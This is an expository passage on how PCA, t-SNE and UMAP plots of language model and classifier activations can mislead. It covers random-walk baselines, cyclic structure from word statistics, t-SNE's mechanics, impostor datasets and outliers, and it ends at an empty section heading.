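Activations in a language model can be ordered by token position or by layer. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) plotted both orderings for GPT-2 and LLaMA, using passages from old books. To isolate the effect of position, they averaged the activations over passages and middle layers, rescaled them to length one, and plotted all 15 pairs of the first six principal components. They did not compare the results with a random walk.

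In GPT-2, the positions formed a clear pattern in every pair of the first six principal components. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and earlier work had found that these position vectors lie on a kind of helix. But a random walk over 1,024 positions would also give a clear pattern in all 15 pairs, because its first six components are cosines. A helix needs two components that oscillate at the same frequency with equal variance, a quarter of a cycle apart, and a third that changes steadily. In a random walk, each frequency occurs only once, and the first component has four times the variance of the second. Comparing the components' frequencies and variances would therefore distinguish a helix from a random walk better than looking at the plots.

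The smoothness of GPT-2's curve comes from training. Before training, the position vectors are independent random numbers, so those for positions 500 and 501 are no more alike than those for 1 and 1,000. Training makes the vectors for neighbouring positions similar, and this similarity is enough to explain the arcs and loops in the plots.

LLaMA rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, instead of using position vectors. The rotation affects the attention weights. In PCA plots of LLaMA, the earliest positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud, but this pattern did not appear in pairs of later components. Ning and colleagues say the plots aren't enough to determine whether the pattern comes from the rotation or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows.

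The second explanation requires no learning. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every token so far, and the value vectors have length one and point in random directions. Its output at position t is the average of t random vectors, and the squared distance between the outputs at positions s and t, where s comes before t, is 1/s − 1/t. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the first output is at a distance of 1.00 from the last, the tenth at 0.32, the hundredth at 0.10 and the thousandth at 0.02. Most of the outputs fall into a small cloud, and those at the first few dozen positions form a tail. A plot with a tail and a cloud is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a representation of position, though this doesn't show that LLaMA's tail arises in the same way.

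The layer plots show a steady progression from early layers to late ones in both models. The residual stream is a running total, so random updates would also produce a progression. Rescaling the activations to length one doesn't prevent this, because the direction of a running total also changes gradually. In a random walk from zero, the cosine of the angle between the positions after s and t steps is √(s/t), which is 0.98 for steps 30 and 31 but only 0.5 for steps 8 and 32. *The purposeful drunkard* describes layer plots in which people interpreted the first component as a behaviour that develops with depth and the second as one that peaks in the middle layers. The first two cosine curves that PCA produces from a random walk have the same shapes.

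When Ning and colleagues plotted the separate updates instead of the running total, the outputs of attention blocks and feed-forward blocks occupied different regions across many layers. Independent random steps don't explain this separation, because they would not differ by the type of block that produced them. An untrained copy of each model would show how much of the separation comes from the architecture.

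### Circles that come from word statistics

The twelve months form a circle in language models, and this circle is real. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to the models' training text. They start with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on the interval between them, so it is about the same for April and June as for October and December.

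An example with four seasons shows why this gives a circle. Suppose each season's vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season's vector and 0.2 with the opposite season's. After centring, the table of inner products has eigenvalues 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The first two components each hold 44 per cent of the variance, and the seasons lie at the four corners of a square, in order. With twelve months, the points lie around a circle. The two variances are equal because the calendar is a cycle, so every wave fits it equally well as a sine or a cosine.

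Karkada and colleagues prove that historical years, which don't repeat in a cycle, form an open curve. They assume that the similarity between two years falls off exponentially with the interval between them, which matches the data well. They then derive that each component's variance is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), where k is the component's frequency and σ measures how slowly similarity fades. When σ is large, this is close to the 1/k² of the random walk. The predicted curves agree with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activations of a large language model.

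Their result also applies to probes that read the year of an event, or a city's latitude, from an activation. A linear function of the year is a sum of waves, so a linear probe can recover the year from a few components and gets more accurate with each one added. A probe could recover the step number in a random walk the same way. A successful probe therefore confirms that the order is present, which the smooth curve already implied.

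Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They left out May because it is also a verb. Other words preserved the order, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

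So the circle reflects a fact about the year that shows up in much of the vocabulary. Word embeddings also contain the circle, although they do no calculations with months, so finding it in a language model isn't enough to show that the model calculates with it. Karkada and colleagues cite other work in which models do use such curves, for example to add months.

### Comparisons for ordered data

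Shuffling is the most obvious null comparison, but it is easy to get wrong. Shuffling only the order of the points leaves the PCA plot unchanged, because PCA doesn't use their order. The shuffle has to change the points themselves. *Stable Neural Population Dynamics in the Regression Subspace for Continuous and Categorical Task Parameters in Monkeys* includes a shuffle that scrambles the time points separately for each neuron, and compares the explained variance of the result with that of the original data. A random walk would easily pass such a test. In the 1,000-step example, scrambling each coordinate separately would cut the first component's share of the variance from 61 per cent to well under 1 per cent. Passing therefore rules out independent noise but not a smooth random process.

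A better shuffle preserves the smoothness. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics during Choice Behavior* tested whether a mouse's brain activity could be used to tell how far a trial had progressed. For comparison, the researchers shifted each trial's recording in time by a random amount, the same for every neuron, and wrapped the end round to the start. This left the activity almost as smooth but broke its link to the stage of the trial. They did this 500 times for each mouse and counted how often the shifted data did as well as the real data.

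In training runs and layers, each point is the previous one plus an update, so the natural comparison is a random walk with matching step sizes. One can build it by taking the real updates, flipping the sign of each at random and adding them up again, then rerun PCA. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear regression model whose steps shrank exponentially, and a random walk with steps shrinking at the same rate gave very similar plots. If the walk had used equal steps, someone might have mistaken the difference for structure in the learning.

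Another option is to compare the plot with one from an untrained copy of the network. For layer plots, the untrained copy is close to a matched random walk, with the same number of blocks and the same normalisation as the trained network. For plots of the months, it should produce no circle, since an untrained model's word vectors are unrelated to one another.

To test whether a model uses the curve, a researcher has to change activations along it. For example, they could move an activation from April's place on the circle to July's and check whether the model's answer to "two months later" changes from June to September. A shift of the same size in a direction off the circle would serve as the control.

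## How t-SNE and UMAP place points on a map

A PCA plot is a projection, so a formula gives each dot its position and each axis is a direction in the activation space. t-SNE and UMAP, which have no such formula, start with dots on a page and move them step by step until activations that are close together in the full space have dots close together on the page. People usually call the result a map.

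### Neighbour probabilities

t-SNE comes from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It first turns distances into probabilities. For an activation xᵢ, the probability of picking xⱼ as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over every activation except i. The width σᵢ determines how fast the probability falls with distance, and each activation has its own. The user sets the widths indirectly, by choosing one perplexity for the whole data set:

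perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

If k neighbours share the probability equally, the perplexity is k, so perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. For each activation, the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that produces the chosen perplexity.

Suppose three activations lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from another activation. With σ = 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is 1.72. If the distances were 10, 20 and 30 and the user chose the same perplexity, t-SNE would set σ to 10 and compute the same three probabilities.

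The algorithm then averages the two directions, with n for the number of activations:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

This gives even an outlier a total probability of at least 1/(2n). Without it, an outlier would have almost no probability with any other point, and its dot could go nearly anywhere on the map.

### Crowding and the heavy tail

An older method, SNE, measured similarity on the map with the same bell-shaped curve it used in the full space. Its clusters tended to collapse into the middle of the map because two dimensions have too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat map only three can.

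A flat map has far less room for distant neighbours than a high-dimensional space does. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. If activations fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, then for every neighbour within distance 1 of a given activation, there are 1,023 between distances 1 and 2. To keep the closest neighbours within distance 1 and give every dot the same area, the map would have to spread the others out to distance 32. Under a bell curve, dots that far apart have almost no similarity, less than their activations have, so the method pulls each pair slightly closer. There are so many of these pairs that their combined pull squeezes the dots together.

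Van der Maaten and Hinton therefore gave the map a curve that falls off more slowly, the Student t-distribution that supplies the "t" in the name. For dots yᵢ and yⱼ, the similarity is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs of dots. The table shows how far apart two dots must be for their similarity, before dividing by that sum, to fall to a given level.

| Similarity (1 = same place) | Distance, bell curve | Distance, heavy tail |
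|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 3.0 | 100 |

t-SNE measures similarity between points on the map with a heavy-tailed curve, the Student t-distribution. Compared with a Gaussian, this curve hardly changes the distance between close pairs, but moderately dissimilar points can sit far apart without being pulled together. Some of the white space on a t-SNE map comes from this choice of curve.

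### Moving the dots

The algorithm tries to make the q's match the p's by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This loss penalises separating near neighbours much more than placing unrelated activations side by side. If two near neighbours have p = 0.01 but the map gives them q = 0.0001, the pair adds 0.046 to the sum. If the map puts two unrelated activations side by side, with the values reversed, the pair's own term is only −0.0005. The second error still raises the loss slightly, because the q's must add up to 1, so giving similarity to one pair leaves less for the others.

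At each step, the algorithm moves every dot a little way against the gradient

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

so a pair moves together when p is larger than q and apart when it is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps from random positions near the centre. For the first 50, they multiplied all the p's by 4, a trick known as early exaggeration. The extra attraction pulls clusters into tight clumps, which leaves them room to move past one another. The later standard implementation multiplies by 12 for 250 steps, according to Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*.

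Van der Maaten and Hinton also used PCA to reduce their data to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE, partly to save time. Many researchers still do something similar, and t-SNE cannot recover a feature that PCA has dropped.

### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) in *UMAP* (2018). They justify it with geometry and topology, but the procedure resembles t-SNE's. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) compares the two as members of one family.

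1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each activation. The user chooses k, which plays the part of perplexity.
2. Give each neighbour the weight v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), where dᵢⱼ is its distance and ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has weight 1. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ until the weights add up to log₂ k.
3. Combine the two directions into vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i)v(i|j).
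4. Define similarity on the map as wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ). With a = b = 1 this is t-SNE's curve, without the division by a total.
5. Move the dots to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ [vᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log(1 − wᵢⱼ)].

The second term of the cross-entropy directly penalises unrelated dots that lie close together, which pushes them apart. To save time, UMAP computes this repulsion for only a random sample of pairs at each step.

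### Axes, sizes and gaps

The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no meaning. Both methods use a loss that depends only on the distances between dots, so rotating or mirroring the map doesn't change the loss. t-SNE also has no rule for placing a new activation on a finished map, because adding a dot changes the loss used to place all the others.

The size of a cluster on the map doesn't show how spread out its activations are. In the example with three neighbours, multiplying every distance by ten left the probabilities unchanged, and the same happens with an isolated cluster. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, mapped two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and they came out about the same size. The map loses differences in density for the same reason. UMAP's weights also adapt to local distances. Its theory assumes that the data lie evenly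 on a curved surface, as *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) explains, so it counts a given distance as longer in a dense region than in a sparse one. Ghojogh and colleagues describe a variant, DensMAP, that preserves density.

The gaps between clusters are easy to misread. In t-SNE, if two clusters are 10 widths apart, the bell curve gives a pair of points that spans them a value of about 2 × 10⁻²², and at 100 widths the value is smaller still. Both values are effectively zero, so the two distances have almost the same effect on the loss. UMAP gives zero weight to the link from an activation to any other outside its k nearest, however far away it is. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers and reports that practitioners frequently use such maps to study how clusters relate to one another,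 even though the maps often misrepresent the distances between them.

### Perplexity and starting positions

Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend a perplexity between 5 and 50 and describe the results as fairly robust to changes in it. Wattenberg and colleagues found more variation when they generated three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At lower perplexities the clusters looked equidistant, but at 50 the map showed the right arrangement.

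Judging by the formulas, this happens because each point has only 49 others in its own cluster, so a perplexity of 50 forces some of its probability into the other clusters, and the nearer cluster gets more. With 200 points per cluster, a point can find 50 neighbours within its own cluster, and none of the perplexities tried gave the right distances. *Preserving global structure*, part of the documentation for the popular t-SNE library openTSNE, likewise recommends larger perplexities for large-scale structure and compares 30 with 500.

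Very low perplexity causes a different problem. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2, the map seemed to show dramatic clusters, while at 30 the points were spread almost evenly, which is closer to the truth. In another test, they placed a tight group of points inside a group 50 times as dispersed. At perplexity 50, the outer group became a ring that a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure.

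The starting positions matter because distant activations have almost no p between them. The algorithm pulls neighbours together, but nothing in the loss restores the overall arrangement. Kobak and Linderman showed this in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021) with 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From random positions, t-SNE produced a knotted curve and UMAP a tangled curve with breaks in it. Both recovered the circle from informative starting positions, which came from PCA for t-SNE and from Laplacian eigenmaps, the default method, for UMAP.

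They then repeated a comparison on three large cell datasets, using two scores. One is the correlation between distances in the full space and distances on the map. The other measures how well maps of random subsamples agree with the map of the full dataset.

| Method and start | Distance correlation, three sets | Agreement, three sets |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
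| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

The points' starting positions matter far more than the choice of algorithm. Kobak and Linderman found no evidence that the UMAP algorithm itself preserves global structure better than t-SNE, although *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) repeats this common view. Even with good starting positions, a correlation of 0.28 leaves most of the variation in distances unexplained. A map that comes out the same every time may only be reproducing its starting positions.

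Kobak and Linderman also note that UMAP's clusters look tighter than t-SNE's, with more white space between them, and that t-SNE gives a very similar picture if one increases the attraction between points. How compact a cluster looks therefore depends on the settings as well as the data.

### When t-SNE is guaranteed to show clusters

Clusters on a map can still be informative. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that, under certain conditions, early exaggeration shrinks each cluster on the map exponentially fast to a small ball. The data must already have clusters. Any two activations in the same cluster must have at least a tenth of the probability they would have if each activation divided its probability evenly within its cluster. The dots must start close together, and the exaggeration and step size must suit the number of activations. They estimate that the standard settings are suitable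 for up to roughly 20,000 activations. The final size of the ball depends on how much probability goes to other clusters.

Their proof left open the possibility that two clusters would shrink to the same place, though they considered this extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out, with high probability, for clusters that are well separated and roughly spherical. Their conditions are:

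- Every cluster has at least a tenth of the average number of points.
- Distances within a cluster are nearly equal. No two points are much closer than a typical distance for that cluster, and each point has more than half of its cluster within that distance.
- Points in different clusters are further apart than the typical distance in either one, by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

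A parameter γ controls how nearly equal the distances within a cluster must be and how wide the margin between clusters must be. With γ = 0.1, 10,000 points and a typical distance of 1, points in the same cluster must be at least 0.95 apart, and points in different clusters at least 1.39 apart. t-SNE with early exaggeration then produces a map on which any two dots in the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot in another cluster.

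Round clouds in a space with many dimensions meet the requirement of nearly equal distances, because most pairs of points in such a cloud are about equally far apart. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, up to logarithmic factors, while each cloud has a radius of about √d. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a separation on the order of 10 for clouds of radius 100. Arora and colleagues give an example of ten overlapping Gaussian clouds that t-SNE separated and PCA merged. They also proved a weaker result for two clouds with the same centre, where t-SNE shows the tighter one as a cluster if the other is between 1.5 and 10 times as dispersed.

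Both proofs show that clusters in the data appear on the map if certain conditions are met. Clusters on a map don't have to exist in the data, since t-SNE at perplexity 2 produces clumps even from random noise. Real activations also don't always meet the proofs' conditions. In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) often found that classes formed long, comet-like shapes stretching towards a common centre rather than round clusters.

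### Classifiers, layer by layer

Maps of image classifiers are easier to check than most because the images have labels. t-SNE doesn't use these labels, so if points coloured by label gather in separate regions, the labels didn't cause the grouping. Van der Maaten and Hinton reported one such check for handwritten digits, in which they classified each digit by its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75 per cent with the original 784 pixels and 5.13 per cent with the two map coordinates.

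*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) used t-SNE to compare layers and stages of training. It mapped 2,000 test images at a time and scored each map by its neighbourhood hit, the average share of an image's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to its own class.

| Images | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
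| Handwritten digits | Raw pixels | 89.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Last hidden layer, untrained | 83.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Last hidden layer, trained | 98.4% |
| House numbers | Last hidden layer, untrained | 20.9% |
| House numbers | First hidden layer, trained | 52.8% |
| House numbers | Last hidden layer, trained | 67.0% |
| House numbers | Last hidden layer, trained convolutional network | 85.0% |

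The untrained network serves as a baseline. For handwritten digits, most of the separation was already present in the images, so a map of the trained network alone would have exaggerated the effect of training. For house numbers, training produced most of the separation. Rauber and colleagues computed the neighbourhood hit on the map, so the map's distortions affect it. The convolutional network's better score has independent support, since it classified 93.8 per cent of house numbers correctly, compared with 77.4 per cent for the plain network. The comparison between the first and last layers lacks such support, which counting the six nearest activations in the full space would have provided.

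In these maps, each house-number digit formed two clusters, one of light digits on dark backgrounds and one of dark digits on light backgrounds. This led Rauber and colleagues to filter the images to keep only their edges, which removed the difference, and retrain the networks. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for the plain network and 0.65 for the convolutional one. This supports their idea that the distinction had made the task harder, although the filter also removed colour and shading, which may account for some of the gain.

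Overlap on a map is weaker evidence than separation, as Rauber and colleagues acknowledge. On small colour photographs, the neighbourhood hit was only 53.4 per cent, yet the network classified 78.7 per cent of them correctly.

Hoyt and Owen followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 16 of its blocks as it classified pictures of clothing. To make the maps comparable, they reduced the activations at each layer to 50 principal components and used the same random seed throughout. Trousers were separate by layer 17 and sandals by layer 69. Sneakers and ankle boots had separated from each other by layer 101, but shirts, coats and other tops separated only near the end, at layer 173.

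They also trained a simple linear classifier on the activations at each layer. For a second network, which classified photographs, the classifier's accuracy on test images rose until layer 30 and barely improved afterwards. But on the map of layer 30, groups were only beginning to form, and cats and dogs stayed connected until the second-to-last layer shown. Someone who relied on the maps would think most of the separation happened later than it did. The link between cats and dogs did match the network's errors, though, since the network confused those two classes more than any others.

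Differences within a class can fade in later layers without disappearing, as they did for bags. Up to layer 49, bags formed two distinct clusters on the map, one of bags with raised handles and the other of clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by the last layer. Hoyt and Owen checked this in the full space by drawing a histogram of the bag activations along their first principal component at each layer. The two peaks moved closer together but were still distinguishable at the last layer, and the images at the two extremes were still different kinds of bag.

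In the same check, the histogram for sandals at intermediate layers also had two peaks, one for flat sandals and one for high-heeled ones, although t-SNE had not placed them in two clear groups.

A textbook from September 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, still recommends t-SNE for seeing whether a classifier separates its classes. Its example maps the 16 numbers that feed the final classifier, with a default perplexity of 15 and one random seed. The book says the map is useful for checking whether images from the same class cluster together, which is an appropriate use because it concerns which points are neighbours. But it overstates what t-SNE does by describing the projection as "preserving local neighborhoods". t-SNE is designed to preserve them but can't always do so, because 17 points can be equally far apart in 16 dimensions but not on a two-dimensional map. If the classes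 mixed on the map, the classifier's accuracy on the 16 numbers would be the better guide to whether they were separable. Researchers who map a language model's activations often colour the dots by a property the model has no classifier for, such as whether a request is harmful. To make the same check, they would need to train a probe on the full activations.

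## False clusters, missing clusters and hidden outliers in t-SNE maps

The proofs about t-SNE start from clustered data, but someone reading a map has to infer the structure of the activations from the picture. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that this inference is unsafe, because a map does not determine how well separated the clusters are in the data or how far away an outlier lies.

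### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Suppose we add the same number C to the squared distance between every two activations. In the formula for t-SNE's neighbour probabilities, each exponential becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−C/2σᵢ²) × exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²)

The first factor is the same for every neighbour of xᵢ, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator and the probabilities don't change. This is true for any width σᵢ, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity also ends at the same value.

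The table shows an activation with two neighbours, with 2σ² = 1.

| Squared distances | Distances | Exponentials | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1.00 and 1.73 | 0.368 and 0.050 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 101 and 103 | 10.05 and 10.15 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.88 and 0.12 |

t-SNE computes the same probabilities for both rows, although one neighbour is 73 per cent further away than the other in the first row and 1 per cent further away in the second.

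Activations with the larger distances always exist. One way to build them is to give each activation its own new coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that activation and zero for the others. Any two activations then differ in two new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

### Impostor datasets

Bergam and colleagues measure how strong clusters are with the silhouette score. For each point, a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the data set's score is the average over all points. If squared distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them, the score is 0.42. Adding 100 to every squared distance reduces the score to 0.01, and adding 10,000 reduces it to 0.0001. The neighbour probabilities are the same in all three cases.

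Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that for any clustered data set, there is another with a lower silhouette score from which t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps, at every perplexity. The second data set's score can be any fraction of the original's, however small. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score close to zero.

They call the second data set an impostor, and their recipe for making one is short.

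1. Compute the table of squared distances between all the points.
2. Rescale it so that the largest entry is a small number, such as 0.01.
3. Add 1 to every entry off the diagonal.
4. Use classical multidimensional scaling to find points with these squared distances.

Step 2 is harmless because rescaling every distance leaves the probabilities unchanged. After step 3, every squared distance lies between 1 and 1.01.

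Bergam and colleagues applied this recipe to measurements of 2,638 blood cells, each a vector of 50 numbers. The maps of the real cells and the impostor were nearly identical, but a direct plot of the distances showed much weaker clusters in the impostor. UMAP also produced the same clusters for both, but in different places.

The share of variance explained by each principal component would have revealed the impostor data set. Adding a constant to the squared distances stretches the axes of a PCA plot without changing the order of the points along them, but it also spreads the variance over every available direction. As the constant grows, each component's share approaches 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of points. For 2,638 cells, that is 0.04 per cent. Running PCA before t-SNE stops the maps from matching exactly, but in a test with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions,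 data sets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

Steps 2 and 3 can also bring any data set as close as we like to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. Two data sets with completely different maps therefore have impostors that are almost identical to each other. When Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances in a 200-point simplex by at most about 1 per cent, t-SNE produced very different maps. They chose these changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that random errors of 1 per cent would do the same. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so small changes to them can matter too.

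t-SNE can also exaggerate separation in data that nobody has manipulated. In the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. They warn that on such maps a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. They also mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue at ages from 0 to 120 days. The cells develop continuously, but UMAP and especially t-SNE split them into separate clusters and lost the progression. t-SNE could misplace a neural network activation halfway between two groups in the same way.

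### One extra point

Bergam and colleagues also drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a PCA plot hardly changed. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

A single point can do this because most points in a high-dimensional cloud are closer to its centre than to one another. If each coordinate has variance 1, two points in the same cloud are about √4000, or 63, apart, but each is only about √2000, or 45, from the centre, plus a little for the gap between the clouds. The inserted point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and it takes probability away from the pairs that held each cluster together.

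The effect grows as perplexity falls. At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at this perplexity, a set with two clusters and a silhouette score of 0.42 has the same probabilities as a set with no clusters once the extra point is added to each. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

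The experiment closest to work on language models used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, turned each article into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Bergam and colleagues added 220 points, each made by averaging a cluster centre with ten random articles, to link articles on different topics. These points roughly halved the map's silhouette score, calculated from the original articles only. When the researchers instead added 1,100 distant outliers, about half the number of articles, the topics stayed as distinct as before.

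Such points can also occur naturally. High-dimensional data can contain hubs, which are points close to many others, and a bland or repetitive text might well produce one. How often hubs distort maps of activations is unknown, because the experiments used points designed to distort them.

### Outliers drawn close to the rest

The 1,100 outliers did little harm because t-SNE places outliers near the other points. It gives every activation a total similarity to the others of at least 1/(2n). If an outlier's dot moves far away on the map, its similarity to the other dots falls below that minimum, and the gradient pulls it back.

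Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how far t-SNE can place an outlier from the other points. They divide the width of the empty gap between the outlier and all the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller. In any map where t-SNE can come to rest, this ratio is at most 3.266 plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of points grows. The paper's discussion gives about 3.6, but the proof supports 3.266. So even if an activation lies a thousand diameters from the rest, its dot can be no more than about three and a quarter diameters away. In their experiments the ratio seldom passed 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other dots.

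One test used 5,050 records of financial activity, of which 50 were fraudulent. The fraudulent records were outliers in the full data. PCA kept most of them apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary records. But outliers can also dominate a PCA plot, as they did in a second test that added 100 outliers to two Gaussian clouds. t-SNE blended those outliers into the clusters. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often left them at the edge. Measuring distances in the full space is therefore a more reliable way to find unusual activations, such as a model's response to a rare kind of prompt.

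### Clusters that never appear

t-SNE can also miss clusters that are plainly present. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, collected five data sets, ranging from 58,000 shuttle records to 11 million simulated particle collisions. In each set, the table of neighbour probabilities had a clear block structure, with high values mostly within clusters. The information was therefore in t-SNE's input, and the method lost it while placing the dots. Three of the maps looked like a single diamond full of small fragments, one was nearly a ball, and the largest was a tangle.

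Poor settings don't seem to explain the missing clusters in the three smallest sets, even though all five sets exceed the roughly 20,000 points for which, by Linderman and Steinerberger's estimate, the standard settings suit t-SNE. Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150 on these three sets and changed how fast similarity falls off on the map, but neither helped. They also tried two other ways of minimising the loss. One reached a lower loss than the original algorithm on all three sets, but the clusters still didn't appear. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly, although its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss. On these data, then, layouts that show the clusters less clearly score better on the loss that t-SNE minimises.

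Yang and colleagues also checked whether real data satisfy the conditions in the two proofs that t-SNE shows clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger's proof requires a minimum probability for every pair in the same cluster. At standard settings, 23 per cent of such pairs fell short in a set of object photographs, as did 48 per cent in a set of handwritten digits. Arora and colleagues' condition on the separation between clusters failed for every set that Yang and colleagues tested. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that maps of these data are right, even for the two image sets, which are standard demonstrations of t-SNE. A map can still be right when the conditions fail.

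### Neighbourhoods that do not fit on a page

No algorithm can preserve every neighbourhood on a flat map. Suppose an activation has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. A faithful map would place neighbours less than some distance r apart and all other pairs at least r apart. All six dots would then be within r of the activation's dot, and lines from that dot to at least two of them would form an angle of 60 degrees or less. Those two dots would be less than r apart, even though they don't represent neighbours. A flat map can therefore fit at most five such neighbours.

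Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) studied how many dimensions a map needs in general in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They treat the data as a graph with a link between every two neighbours, and require a layout to place linked points less than r apart and unlinked points at least αr apart. With α = 1, one can recover every link from the layout. With a smaller α, some unlinked points can be closer together than some linked ones.

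For α = 1 and ordinary straight-line distances, almost all graphs with n points need a dimension of at least n/15 − 1/4, on a scale that counts the plane as 3. For 1,000 points this is about 66. Allowing overlap or other kinds of distance lowers the requirement sharply, but for almost all graphs it still grows with the logarithm of n.

"Almost all graphs" describes real data less well than it sounds. In a graph picked uniformly at random, each pair of points has an even chance of being linked, so each of 1,000 points has about 500 neighbours. A t-SNE map typically uses a few dozen neighbours per point. For graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, the required dimension grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of points, even in ordinary space. Snoeck and colleagues also name some easy exceptions, such as paths, cycles and groups in which every point is a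 neighbour of every other. Activations along a curve or in a few very tight clusters may be close to these.

In random graphs with more links within clusters than between them, Snoeck and colleagues found that the dimension required by their bound still grew with the number of points. It grew with the number of clusters instead only when every point in a cluster was linked to every other and the layout didn't need a clear gap between linked and unlinked pairs. This doesn't contradict the proofs that t-SNE shows clusters, because a map can separate the clusters correctly while scrambling the neighbours inside each one.

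### Noise or a weak cluster?

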